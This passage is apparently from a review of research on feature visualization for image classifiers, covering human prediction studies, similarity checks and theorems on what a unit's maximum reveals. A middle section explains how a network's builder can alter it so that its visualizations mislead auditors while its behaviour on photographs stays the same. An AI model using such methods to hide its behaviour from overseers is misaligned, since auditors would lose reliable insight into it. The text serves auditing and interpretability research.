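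The equal averages rule out a large average advantage across these 18 units, but not an advantage for particular ones. Each unit received only 50 answers per condition, so a single score has a margin of error of roughly 13 points. The causal argument matters most for units like the supposed baseball detector, where photographs and synthetic images suggest different answers. The researchers chose their main units at random and may have included few like this.

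A covering square is also a crude way to remove a cause, because its fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover whatever drives the unit, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge. A square large enough to hide a dog's eyes may also hide much of the face. If a unit responds to a texture throughout the picture, the square removes only some of that texture.

The square also adds straight edges, which early units may respond to. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out pixels pushes a network's predictions towards unrelated classes and interferes with its use of the rest of the picture. In an example that the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* takes from that study, a network labels a partly masked photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, apparently because of the pattern of the masks. According to the textbook, filling the gaps with an average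 colour doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this by comparing the network's five most likely classes before and after covering part of a photograph with a square. The two lists overlapped for 97.8% of the photographs. One square is much less disruptive than many, so this result is reassuring about the network's final output. It is weaker evidence about the 18 units, because a unit's activation can change a lot while the final classes stay much the same.

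### The same test on other networks

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) adapted the test to output units of three other networks, VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. In a pilot with 42 people, those who saw no reference images were right 83% of the time. The square that left the activation highest was often on the background, so the answer was obvious. For the main experiment, the researchers moved that square onto another object or a different part of the same object.

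The main analysis covered 174 people. Those who saw standard images, made by the method of *Feature Visualization*, did not do significantly better than those who saw none, while those who saw images made by the newer method, MACO, did. The effect of the standard images was nearly the same size as in the 2021 experiment. The coefficients that Fel and colleagues report imply that standard images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.3. The rise from 60% to 67% in the 2021 experiment is a factor of (0.67/0.33)/(0.60/0.40), or about 1.35. Both experiments are consistent with a small benefit, but only the 2021 result was statistically distinguishable from zero. Fel and colleagues did not include natural exemplars, so their results can't show whether any synthetic images reveal causes better than photographs do.

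This kind of test needs a group that sees no reference images. When Görgün and colleagues used the same protocol for nine units inside a ResNet50, people who saw standard synthetic images were right 87% of the time. That is higher than the earlier 67%, but they report no score for people without reference images, and in the pilot such people were right 83% of the time.

### A sharper test

A better experiment would vary the possible causes separately. For the dog detector, it would need four versions of a picture: with and without the eyes, and with and without the rest of the face. Let a₁₁ be the activation with both, a₁₀ with only the eyes, a₀₁ with only the rest of the face and a₀₀ with neither. The average effect of the eyes is then

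½[(a₁₁ − a₀₁) + (a₁₀ − a₀₀)],

and swapping a₀₁ and a₁₀ gives the effect of the rest of the face. If the first is large and the second is near zero, the unit responds to eyes. If only a₁₁ is high, it needs both. The drawn curves and angles in *Curve Detectors* followed the same principle, but dog faces are much harder to draw to order.

Researchers could make the four versions by editing the picture and filling each gap with a plausible background, which would avoid the artificial edges of a square. For vision transformers, *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* recommends leaving the corresponding patches out of the input. Researchers could also change a sparse autoencoder feature inside the network instead of editing the picture.

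The experiment should focus on units whose natural exemplars and synthetic images suggest different causes, and measure each unit's response to the edited pictures before asking people to predict it. This would separate two possible failures that the 2021 scores combine. The synthetic image may not show the real cause, or it may show the cause in a form that people misread. Telling one group of participants the measured cause in words would also show how high a score is possible.

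## Does the network process the images as it processes photographs?

A photograph of a cat presumably activates the "cat" output unit of Inception-V1 through middle-layer units that respond to fur, ears and paws. The synthetic image made for that unit may activate it through other units, because gradient ascent raises the final activation regardless of which units contribute to it.

Geirhos and colleagues built an altered network that processes synthetic images and photographs along separate paths. Their sanity check tests whether something similar happens in ordinary networks.

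### Comparing activations layer by layer

They used output units because the class of each one is known. They fed photographs and synthetic images through Inception-V1, recorded the activations in every layer, and compared three kinds of pairs: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph and a synthetic image of the same class. The different-class pairs provide a baseline, because even unrelated photographs have something in common. For example, a cat and an airplane may both appear against a blue sky.

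The main measure of similarity was Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the activations in each of two lists from highest to lowest and compares the ranks. For n activations without ties, it is

r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of activation i. The result is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Suppose four units have activations of 8, 5, 2 and 1 for a photograph and 50, 80, 20 and 10 for a synthetic image. Only the top two have changed places, so Σ dᵢ² = 2 and r = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. It makes no difference that the second list has much larger numbers. That is convenient, because Borowski and colleagues found that synthetic images activated channels about ten times as strongly as photographs did.

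Geirhos and colleagues relate the check to paths by supposing that each unit on a path has the value 1 and every other unit has the value 0. The correlation between two paths is then 1 when they use the same units and 0 when they overlap only as much as chance predicts. The check itself uses the actual activations instead of ones and zeros.

They then put the results for each layer on a common scale. If the average correlation is r_same for photographs of the same class, r_diff for photographs of different classes and r_syn for photographs and synthetic images, the score is

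(r_syn − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

A score of 1 means that the synthetic images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 means that the synthetic images resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, hypothetical values of 0.50 for r_same, 0.20 for r_diff and 0.23 for r_syn give a score of 0.03/0.30, or 0.1.

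Inception-V1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, the largest with 802,816 activations. The researchers estimated that comparing every pair of images from different classes in ImageNet's validation set would take about 1,800 years. They therefore picked 10 classes at random, made 10 synthetic images for each with the method of *Feature Visualization*, and compared a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

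### Low similarity through most of the network

The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, photographs of a class were about as similar to that class's synthetic images as to photographs of other classes.

The score rose in the last third. Some rise is expected, because the synthetic image has to activate the output unit and the last layers feed into that unit almost directly. Geirhos and colleagues point out that higher similarity there does not mean the activations arose along the same path.

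Differences in the earliest layers would be acceptable, since a useful picture of a cat need not have the colours and edges of a photograph. Differences in the middle layers are more of a problem. *Feature Visualization* describes some of these layers as responding to parts of objects, and a good image of a cat should share those parts with photographs of cats.

Pearson correlation and cosine similarity led to the same conclusion as ranking. Ranking gives thousands of weakly active units as much influence as the few strongly active ones, which could have hidden a real similarity. The other two measures use the activations themselves, so they give more weight to strong ones.

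Scores for individual layers are less dependable. The formula divides by the gap between the two kinds of photograph pairs, and the researchers excluded a layer only if this gap was below 0.01. In a layer with a gap of 0.02, an increase of 0.01 in r_syn would raise the score by half the scale. They also smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring layers, so it shows the broad pattern better than the exact point where similarity begins to rise.

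### Are the images just unfamiliar?

A reviewer asked whether synthetic images fail the check simply because they are unlike the photographs the network was trained on. To find out, Geirhos and colleagues tested two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks are roughly 10 to 15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes.

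They recalculated r_same and r_diff from each collection and put the original r_syn on the new scales. In both collections, photographs of the same class still resembled each other far more than synthetic images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. If unfamiliar pictures generally produced erratic activations, two NINCO photographs of the same thing would have had little in common inside the network, so r_same would have fallen and the synthetic images would have scored much higher.

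An ordinary change in the kind of photograph therefore doesn't explain the gap. A much larger change might, and the researchers leave open the possibility that synthetic images are further from ImageNet than NINCO is. The control also compares unfamiliar photographs only with each other, whereas each pair behind r_syn combines two kinds of picture. A closer control would compare photographs of cats with paintings or drawings of cats. If those pairs also scored near 0, the low scores would be evidence more about the network's sensitivity to style than about feature visualization.

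### How much follows from a low score

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that the synthetic image for a class in Inception-V1 is a poor guide to how the early and middle layers process photographs of that class. Someone who fed the synthetic cat image through the network to find the units that help it recognize cats would probably pick many wrong ones.

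The image could still show something true about the output unit. The dumbbell images of Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network had learned arms as part of a dumbbell. That may be correct even if synthetic and photographed arms activate different units in the layers before the output.

The check also covered only output units, while researchers mostly use feature visualization to study hidden ones. Curve detectors, for example, are hidden units only a few layers from the pixels, so synthetic images have fewer alternative routes by which to activate them. Tests with drawings and photographs also confirmed what the synthetic images had suggested about these detectors. Running the check on a hidden unit would require a substitute for class photographs, such as natural images that strongly activate the unit.

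Geirhos and colleagues also did not test networks other than Inception-V1, and they acknowledge that the results might differ there. Some evidence from Görgün and colleagues suggests that other networks have the same problem. They made images for output units of five newer networks with the standard Fourier method and had each network classify its own images. The networks chose the intended class for only 16% to 60% of the images. Görgün and colleagues also plotted activations from the second-to-last layer for five dog breeds on a two-dimensional map. The photographs formed five separate clusters, but the standard synthetic images for all five breeds landed on a single point away from the photographs. Such maps can distort distances, so the classification results are stronger evidence.

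Part of the gap in Inception-V1 may come from where objects appear in the images. The check treats every position in a channel as a separate activation. If a photograph shows one cat in the middle and a synthetic image shows several cat faces around the edges, the same channels may respond in different places, and the correlation will be low. Photographs of one class also differ in layout, but probably less, since photographers tend to put their subject near the centre. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

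Similar activations are only indirect evidence that the network processes two images through the same units. A unit can be active without affecting the output, so the outputs for two images may depend on the same few units even if thousands of irrelevant activations differ. Researchers have to switch units off to test directly which ones the output depends on.

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, did this for heatmaps, a different kind of explanation that ranks the pixels of a photograph by importance. A common test of a heatmap reveals the pixels in order of rank and measures the network's confidence in its original prediction as more of them appear. Zhang and McMillan optimized the ranking to maximize this score. For each complete photograph, they then switched off channels in a late layer one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal weakened the prediction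 most, until the predicted probability had fallen by more than half. With those channels off, the optimized rankings in convolutional networks kept about 79% to 82% of their score. The network was therefore making its prediction from the partly revealed photographs largely without the channels it relied on for the complete photograph.

The activations had also moved far from those of the complete photographs, so the indirect sign was consistent with the direct test. This makes the interpretation of Geirhos and colleagues more plausible, because here too, optimizing an input for a high output made the network use a different route. But it isn't evidence about synthetic images. To test those, one could identify the channels that support "cat" in photographs, switch them off, and measure how much of the synthetic image's activation remains.

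Geirhos and colleagues also suggest that their result may explain why people predict activations better from natural exemplars than from synthetic images. The connection is loose, because Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues tested people on hidden units and showed them only pictures, not activations. A simpler explanation is that natural exemplars resemble the photographs in the questions.

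### Images that score higher than photographs

Geirhos and colleagues recommend the check for any new visualization method. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) applied it to a method that starts from a photograph instead of random noise. The method changes the photograph to raise the activation of a chosen unit, with a penalty for moving an early layer's activations away from their original values. The result is an exaggerated version of the photograph.

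The experiment again used Inception-V1, with 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 random classes and Pearson correlation as the measure. Ordinary feature visualizations again did badly. On average, the accentuated images matched photographs of their class better than those photographs matched each other, so they would score above 1 on the scale of Geirhos and colleagues. The comparison left out pairs made up of an accentuated image and its own starting photograph, so the result was not just due to the resemblance between the two.

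Without the penalty, the images became more like ordinary feature visualizations. A moderate penalty worked best, while a very strong one gave excellent similarity in the early layers but lower similarity in the later ones.

A score above 1 is possible, even though Geirhos and colleagues treat the similarity of same-class photographs as an upper bound, because each photograph has peculiarities that lower its correlation with the others. Suppose the activations for a photograph are the sum of a pattern common to the class and an unrelated individual part. If two photographs have a Pearson correlation of r, then each has a correlation of √r with the common pattern alone. With the invented values from before, √0.50 is about 0.71, and the score is (0.71 − 0.20)/0.30, or 1.7. An image that captured exactly what is typical of a class should therefore score higher than a photograph, which makes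 scores near 0 look worse.

However, the accentuated images had a considerable advantage because they began as photographs of the right class and the penalty kept their activations close to those of photographs. Görgün and colleagues go further by optimizing their images to match the activations of real photographs, so a high score for their method would mainly show that the optimization had worked.

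### The cow on grass

Passing the check is necessary but not sufficient for a visualization to be reliable, as an example from Geirhos and colleagues shows. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit thought to detect cows responds only to grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass the check because it would activate much the same units as the photographs do, but anyone who looked at it would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

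The cow doesn't increase the unit's activation, so it would have to come from something other than gradient ascent, such as an image generator trained on these photographs. Natural exemplars have the same weakness. They pass the test automatically because they are photographs, and in this example they would all show cows.

The check can also give an accurate image a lower score. If a unit responds to cows but not to grass, its synthetic image should show a cow without grass. Photographs of cows are similar to one another partly because they also show grass, and the synthetic image lacks that similarity. This could lower its score somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain scores near 0, because the cow should still activate units for legs, hides and heads.

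Differences in background occur in practice. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares synthetic images for concepts such as "boat" and "horse", each represented as a direction in a network's activations. It finds these directions in two ways, one based on classification and the other on segmentation, which separates an object from its surroundings. The images for the segmentation-based directions showed boats with less water and horses with less grass or hay. These images are better for representing the horse alone, but photographs of horses in fields would probably match the classification-based images more closely.

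*Feature Accentuation* acknowledges a related conflict in its own method. A visualization may have to look quite unlike the original photograph to expose a unit that relies on the wrong thing, but the penalty discourages such differences. For the supposed cow detector, the most informative image would be a field of grass with no cow in it.

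## Can a network be altered so that its visualizations mislead?

Someone who controls a network can deliberately alter it so that its visualizations mislead. Geirhos and colleagues did this with two widely used image classifiers, and the altered networks still classified photographs almost exactly as before.

### A definition of unreliability

For Geirhos and colleagues, a method is unreliable if a unit's visualization can change while its behaviour on relevant test data stays the same. In their formal version, m(u) is the image that method m produces for unit u, and the method is unreliable if there are units u and v for which

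m(u) = m(v), although u and v behave differently.

Taken literally, the formula is very easy to satisfy. If one unit has activation a(x) and another has 2a(x), both reach their maximum at the same image, but their activations differ on every photograph that activates them. The formula sets no minimum difference between two behaviours, so a demonstration is only interesting if the difference is large.

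Geirhos and colleagues use "relevant test data" to mean natural images such as photographs. An altered unit does behave differently on synthetic images, which is why its visualization changes. The new visualization is correct in the narrow sense that it shows an image that activates the unit strongly, but it misleads people who take it as information about how the unit responds to photographs.

### A feather unit that displays a donut

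In one demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues used the output units of Inception-V1. They produced a unit that responded to photographs of feathers and ignored photographs of donuts. When they visualized it with the standard method of *Feature Visualization*, the image showed a donut.

They then altered the whole output layer. In one version, they shifted every image 100 places along the list of classes, so that each unit displayed another unit's image. In another, the units displayed pictures the researchers had chosen, including the Mona Lisa and a photograph of puppies.

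The Mona Lisa came from the altered network, but it had nothing to do with how that network classified photographs. This weakens an argument that works well for unaltered networks, that a surprising detail, such as the word "Imbewu" in the image for a CLIP unit, tells us about the network because it must have come from there.

Geirhos and colleagues found that small changes to the visualization method did not get around the alteration. For example, leaving out the usual random shifts, rotations and changes of size was not enough, even though the search produces quite different images without them.

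### One image for 512 units

The other demonstration concerned hidden units. Researchers depend on visualizations to interpret these units because they have no known class. Geirhos and colleagues altered a randomly selected middle layer of a ResNet-50 so that all 512 of its units had nearly the same visualization. The units still performed their original, different computations on photographs.

The researchers got the same result in an earlier layer and in more than one layer at once. The result was also the same whether the search started from random noise or a photograph.

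### What the alterations cost

Geirhos and colleagues measured accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs. They also compared the original and altered networks' predictions on ImageNet-V2 and NINCO, the two collections of less familiar photographs from their sanity check.

| Altered network | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after | Same prediction, ImageNet-V2 | Same prediction, NINCO |
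|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inception-V1, output layer | 69.146% | 68.744% | 99.52% | 98.62% |
| ResNet-50, one middle layer | unchanged | unchanged | 100% | 100% |

Inception-V1's accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points, or about 200 of the 50,000 validation photographs. Nobody would notice this drop without the original network for comparison.

Accuracy is a fairly weak test of unchanged behaviour, because a network can make different mistakes and still get the same score. Comparing individual predictions is stricter, and the altered ResNet-50 made the same prediction as the original for all 15,878 photographs in the two extra collections. This doesn't prove that every hidden unit behaved identically or that no photograph would expose the alteration, but ordinary testing would not have found it.

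Geirhos and colleagues also altered a network trained to resist adversarial examples, and again obtained nearly identical images throughout a layer. Accuracy fell slightly this time, from 63.924% to 63.784%. Such networks might have seemed harder to alter, because they react less abruptly to small changes in the input and synthetic images were relatively helpful for the one in the 2023 prediction experiment. Geirhos and colleagues didn't report repeating the donut demonstration with such a network, but they found that synthetic images were still easy to distinguish from photographs, which the demonstration depends on.

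### Why behaviour on photographs leaves this open

Photographs make up a tiny part of all possible images. Testing a network on photographs measures a unit's activation only on that part, whereas activation maximization searches all images for the highest activation and nearly always ends at one that is not a photograph. Two units can therefore have the same activation on every photograph and still have their maxima at completely unrelated images.

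The search's starting point doesn't prevent misleading visualizations either, because the search begins with noise and passes through images that don't look like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues prove that if none of these images could be a photograph, then for any two units there is a network that responds to photographs exactly as one unit does and to every image in the search exactly as the other does. The proof gives no reason to think that ordinary training would produce such a network.

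In the ordinary ResNet-50, synthetic images activated the units far more strongly than any photograph did. In the resistant network, the gap was smaller, and for some units certain photographs produced slightly higher activations than the synthetic image. To alter the visualizations of those units as well, the researchers had to accept small changes in how the network responded to photographs, which explains the loss of accuracy. A visualization method that produced images much closer to photographs would presumably make this kind of deception harder.

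*Don't trust your eyes* is about networks that someone altered, but some of this freedom exists without any intent to deceive. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) discusses how a single training task can have many near-optimal solutions with very different properties. Good results on test photographs do not establish which of these solutions training has found. Whether unaltered networks treat synthetic images differently is a separate question, and the main evidence on it is the low similarity scores for Inception-V1.

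### How realistic is the threat?

The demonstrations assume that the network's builder intends to deceive. The builder may change the network in any way but cannot change the visualization method, its settings or its random starting point. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a startup that wants to hide some of its model's behaviour from a regulator. Research on other explanation methods describes a possible motive: a model may rely on something like gender, and removing this bias would make it less accurate.

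Most developers don't intend to mislead anyone, and Geirhos and colleagues say they don't know whether the scenario will become realistic. They present the altered networks mainly as a proof of concept. Tampering is also not a concern when developers check their own work. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* gives an example in which the images reveal a bug that has been swapping the input's colour channels.

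The deception in Inception-V1 was also incomplete, because it changed the images of only some units. The units that the researchers used to build the deceptive ones kept their true images. Someone who visualized the whole network might therefore still find the feathers, but would not know which images to believe. Geirhos and colleagues leave open the problem of building a network in which every unit's visualization misleads.

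Both manipulations would be easy to notice in practice. A donut is obviously the wrong image for a "feather" output, and 512 identical images would look suspicious. The researchers chose these results because they are easy to verify. Someone trying to deceive would want plausible images for hidden units, which have no labels to check them against. The demonstrations suggest that this is possible, since the researchers could choose what the visualizations showed.

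Whether an alteration is detected depends on whether the network's builder or the auditor adapts last. According to Geirhos and colleagues, it is easy to develop a detection method for a known alteration, and a changed visualization method would probably get around any particular altered network. But a builder who knows about the new method can adapt to it, and many alterations are possible. They expect a contest like the one over adversarial examples, where defences that worked against known attacks often failed against attacks designed to beat them. An auditor would do better to choose the visualization method after receiving the network, and that method would have to differ from the standard one in more than its random transformations.

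Checking a network for unfamiliar parts won't expose every manipulation. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) reports misleading images from networks with an unchanged architecture, and proposes comparing a unit's visualization with its natural exemplars. This check would catch many deceptions, but Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, altered both kinds of image at once.

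Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could help someone deceive an auditor. They think the risk is lower if the weakness is public, because an auditor who trusted the images without question would be much easier to fool.

### What this means for audits

Auditing with feature visualizations is more a hope than an established practice. The 2019 survey suggests building activation maximization into "testbeds for AI applications". Geirhos and colleagues cite *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) as another such proposal, but its claim is broader. It predicts that interpretability will become a key component of audits in sensitive domains, and mentions feature visualization only as one example of a way to explain a model's overall behaviour. It also warns that misleading explanations could create "unjustified trust", the danger that the altered networks illustrate.

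Dishonest developers are a standard concern in research on audits. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act and related laws increasingly require outside assessments of high-risk systems. It also cites research in which providers could manipulate both the explanations and the outputs that auditors see.

How much this matters depends on what an audit is supposed to establish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of companies that build the most capable AI systems. Audits at the two lower levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to find deliberate deception. At the third level, auditors have full access to the models, and they aim to detect most concealment, partly through comprehensive interpretability research. They consider the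 third and fourth levels not yet feasible. The same reasoning applies to image classifiers, although the proposal isn't about them. A method for detecting concealment has to work on a network whose builder has tried to defeat it, and feature visualization on its own doesn't meet that requirement.

These alterations can mislead an auditor who relies on the synthetic images alone. Gradient ascent requires access to the inside of the network, so an auditor who can make the images can also feed in photographs and read the activations. A few photographs of feathers and donuts would have exposed the altered unit in Inception-V1. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) similarly argues that deeper access helps auditors, because many layers of activations are harder to fake than a final output.

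But testing with photographs works only if some of them contain what the unit responds to. Suppose a hidden unit responds to a religious symbol, but its altered visualization shows harmless stripes. Photographs without the symbol would not reveal the problem, and the auditor might never think to include any with it. An accurate visualization would have been most useful here, because it could have shown the auditor something she wasn't looking for.

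Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations are not a reliable tool for an auditor who did not train the network, and recommend using them to explore rather than to confirm. An alarming image, such as a religious symbol, is still worth investigating, because a builder who wants to pass the audit has little reason to plant one. The auditor learns very little from a reassuring image, such as stripes, because both altered and unaltered networks could produce it.

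## What can the maximum tell us about the rest of a unit's behaviour?

Geirhos and colleagues prove that for most kinds of function, including neural networks in general, a viewer who sees a unit's most activating image can conclude almost nothing with certainty about the unit's activation for other images. This is true even if nobody has tampered with the network and the search for the most activating image always succeeds.

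### What the viewer knows

Let f(x) be a unit's activation for image x, with pixel values and activations both scaled between 0 and 1. The viewer receives the image x_min with the lowest activation, the image x_max with the highest, and their activations, f_min and f_max. This is more than most real viewers get, because gradient ascent may miss the true maximum and publications often show only a strongly activating image without its activation.

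The viewer has to predict f(x) for every other image. She can use any rule g(x) that depends on those four things. The error of a rule is the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)| over all possible images, so one bad prediction makes the error large.

One simple rule is to guess the midpoint, m = (f_min + f_max)/2, for every image. Since f(x) never leaves its range,

|f(x) − m| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2.

This is Proposition 1. If activations run from 0 to 1, a viewer who always guesses 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. She can do this without looking at the images, so they are useful here only if they help her guess more accurately.

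### Two units with the same visualization

According to Theorem 1, there is no better rule for several large classes of function. For every rule g and every function f in the class, the class contains another function f′ with the same four items and

largest |f′(x) − g(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2.

An example with a single pixel shows why. Two units both have an activation of 0 for a black pixel (x = 0) and 1 for a white one (x = 1), and both activations rise all the way in between. The first unit reaches only 0.01 at x = 0.9 and then rises steeply. The second is already at 0.99 at x = 0.1. With straight lines between these points, the activations are:

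| Pixel value x | First unit | Second unit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.994 |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two units have identical visualizations, a black pixel for the minimum and a white one for the maximum, but at x = 0.5 their activations differ by about 0.99. Guessing an activation of 0.5 there is wrong by about 0.49 for both units, and any other guess is worse for one of them. The difference between the units is just as large for every input between 0.1 and 0.9.

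The proof uses the same idea. If two functions share a visualization and differ by some amount at x, any guess of the value at x must be wrong by at least half that amount for one of them. Geirhos and colleagues use functions that are flat in places, so the difference equals the full range, but many inputs tie for the minimum or maximum. The two units in the table have no ties, and their difference is slightly less than the full range.

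Theorem 2 covers an easier question: is f(x) nearer to f_max or to f_min? For every rule and every f in these classes that is not constant, there is an f′ with the same visualization and an input x for which

f′(x) > m but g(x) ≤ m, or the other way round.

At x = 0.5, the first unit is near its minimum and the second is near its maximum, so predicting either low or high activation for both would be wrong for one of them.

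Both units are simple enough to occur in a neural network, so knowing that a unit belongs to one doesn't rule out either behaviour. The first unit computes roughly x/90 + 9.89 max(0, x − 0.9), which takes only two neurons of the kind found in Inception-V1 and a weighted sum of their outputs.

### What further knowledge would help?

A viewer may know more about a function than its extremes. Geirhos and colleagues considered a series of assumptions about the function, mostly from weaker to stronger. The table below summarizes their results, with error as a share of the range from f_min to f_max.

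| What the viewer knows about f | Error that no rule can rule out | Can she always tell which end f(x) is nearer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | half | no |
| It is a neural network | half | no |
| It is a trained neural network | half | no |
| It changes at a limited, known rate (Lipschitz) | half, unless the limit is low | only if the limit is low |
| It consists of straight pieces (piecewise affine) | half | no |
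| It never falls or never rises (monotonic) | half | no |
| It is convex | at least a quarter | no |
| It is affine, with several inputs | half in some cases | no |
| It is affine, with one input | none | yes |
| It is constant | none | yes |

"No" means that for nearly every function in the class, there is another that looks the same to the viewer and for which her prediction rule fails. A prediction can still be right, because she might happen to guess the right function.

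The result in the row for trained networks is weaker than it sounds. Geirhos and colleagues count a network as trained if it has the lowest possible average error on some distribution of examples, and they may choose the distribution. They can therefore always find data for which a misleading function is the best solution. Someone studying Inception-V1 knows that it was trained on ImageNet photographs, and the theorem does not cover cases where the training data are known.

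**Convex functions.** The graph of a convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. If f has its minimum of 0 at x = 0 and its maximum of 1 at x = 1, then f(x) can be at most x. The proof compares f(x) = x with a function that stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs to 1. The two functions differ by 0.5 at x = 0.5, so any rule that estimates the value there from the minimum and maximum alone is wrong by at least 0.25 for one of them.

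This quarter is a lower limit on the error, and a viewer may do worse. A function that stays at 0 until x = 0.9 differs from the straight line by 0.9 there, so any single estimate at that point is off by at least 0.45 for one of the two. As the bend moves closer to 1, this error approaches 0.5. Convexity narrows the possible values near the minimum, where f(0.1) must lie between 0 and 0.1, but it constrains them very little near the maximum.

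**Lipschitz functions.** A function is L-Lipschitz if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for all pairs of inputs. Here the distance ‖x − x′‖ is the largest change in any single pixel value. Take f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1 again. If L = 1, f must be the straight line between them. If L = 1.2, f(0.5) can be at most 0.6 and at least 0.4, so a guess of 0.5 is wrong by no more than 0.1. Once L reaches 2, f(0.5) can be anything from 0 to 1, and the knowledge no longer helps at that point.

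If L were below 2 for an image network, a barely visible change of 4/255 to every pixel value could shift the activation by at most about 3% of its range. Adversarial examples suggest that ordinary networks are far less stable than that.

L is also very hard to determine. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) reports upper and lower bounds for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet that are about 40 orders of magnitude apart. It argues that the lower bound is much closer to the network's effective value. But a guarantee needs an upper bound, because a viewer who underestimates L will rule out functions that are possible.

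**Affine functions.** An affine function is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. With one input, its graph is a straight line, and the two extremes are two points on that line. The viewer can recover the whole function:

f(x) = f_min + (f_max − f_min)(x − x_min)/(x_max − x_min).

This no longer works with two inputs. Consider f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and h(x₁, x₂) = 1 − x₂. Both are 0 at (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 0), so they can have the same visualization. But at (1, 1), f is 1 and h is 0. Both are 1-Lipschitz, and no function with this range and these extremes can have a lower Lipschitz constant. So with more than one input, even knowing that L is very low doesn't settle every case.

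These functions have tied maxima. Since f equals 1 wherever x₁ = 1, including at (1, 1), a viewer who saw all the maxima could tell f from h. Removing the ties hardly helps, though. The functions 0.99x₁ + 0.01(1 − x₂) and 0.01x₁ + 0.99(1 − x₂) both have their only minimum at (0, 1) and their only maximum at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) their values are 0.99 and 0.01.

In the most activating image for an affine unit with any number of input pixels, each pixel is white if its weight is positive and black if it is negative. The difference f_max − f_min is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The viewer therefore learns the direction of each pixel's influence and the total influence of all the pixels, but not which pixels matter most.

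As in the earlier two-pixel example, a penalty on the size of the pixel values solves this problem for an affine unit. Real feature visualizations do use regularizers, so the theorems don't apply to them exactly as stated. Geirhos and colleagues expect similar results for many variations on the method, as long as they don't narrow down the possible functions too much. For example, showing several maxima instead of one doesn't solve the problem, because two functions can have the same ten peaks and still differ on the inputs between those peaks.

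### Why people can still do better than chance

Theorem 2 is consistent with the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, in which people who saw synthetic images did better than chance at a prediction task. That task was easier because it used only photographs with extreme activations, while the theorem covers every possible input.

The more important difference is that the theorem concerns guarantees for a whole class of functions, so a person could still interpret a particular unit correctly. People may expect a unit whose image shows curves to respond to photographs of curves, and training may tend to produce units that do. But people can't tell from the image alone whether a unit is one of these.

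Geirhos and colleagues compare this to the "no free lunch" principle: success on some functions comes with failure on others. If there are no restrictions on the function, an example is easy to construct. Keep f unchanged at x_min and x_max, and everywhere else replace f(x) with

f′(x) = f_min + f_max − f(x).

This turns high activations into low ones but leaves the visualization unchanged. Someone who judged 80% of pairs correctly for f would judge 20% of the same pairs correctly for f′. Nothing suggests that ordinary training produces units like f′, although someone can produce similar units by deliberately altering a network.

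Success may require less for more restricted classes of functions. Theorem 2 guarantees only that a rule fails on at least one input, so the rule could still do well on most photographs. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how to recognize the units that people interpret correctly, and suggest that information about the training data or procedure might help.

### Worst case and typical case

One objection is that the theorems describe a worst case. A misleading function can exist without training ever producing one, and a method can be useful even if it sometimes fails.

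Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, not convoluted ones that training would never find, and that each belongs to a large family of similar functions. They accept that some may be much rarer than others in practice, depending on the training data. Calculating how rare would require knowing which functions training on realistic data tends to produce, which would mean solving some very large open problems in learning theory.

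The reply shows that misleading functions are not bizarre, but simplicity doesn't make a function common. A network can easily learn the function of the first unit in the one-pixel example if that function helps it fit its training data. The example doesn't show whether a similar function would help a network trained on photographs.

The theorems also measure errors over all images, while people mostly care about photographs, which usually activate units far less strongly than synthetic images do. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 at its minimum, 10 for its synthetic image and at most 1 for any photograph. A viewer who knows this can correctly say that every photograph is nearer to the minimum, but this doesn't help her tell which photographs activate the unit. An error of half the range would be 5, five times the highest activation of any photograph. How well a viewer does by the theorems'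 standards can therefore differ a lot from how useful her predictions are for photographs, and only experiments can show what typical units are like.

### Are more linear units easier to interpret?

Geirhos and colleagues predicted from their theory that simpler functions should be easier to interpret, and tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1. They took the scores for how well people understood each unit from the synthetic-image version of Zimmermann and colleagues' prediction task.

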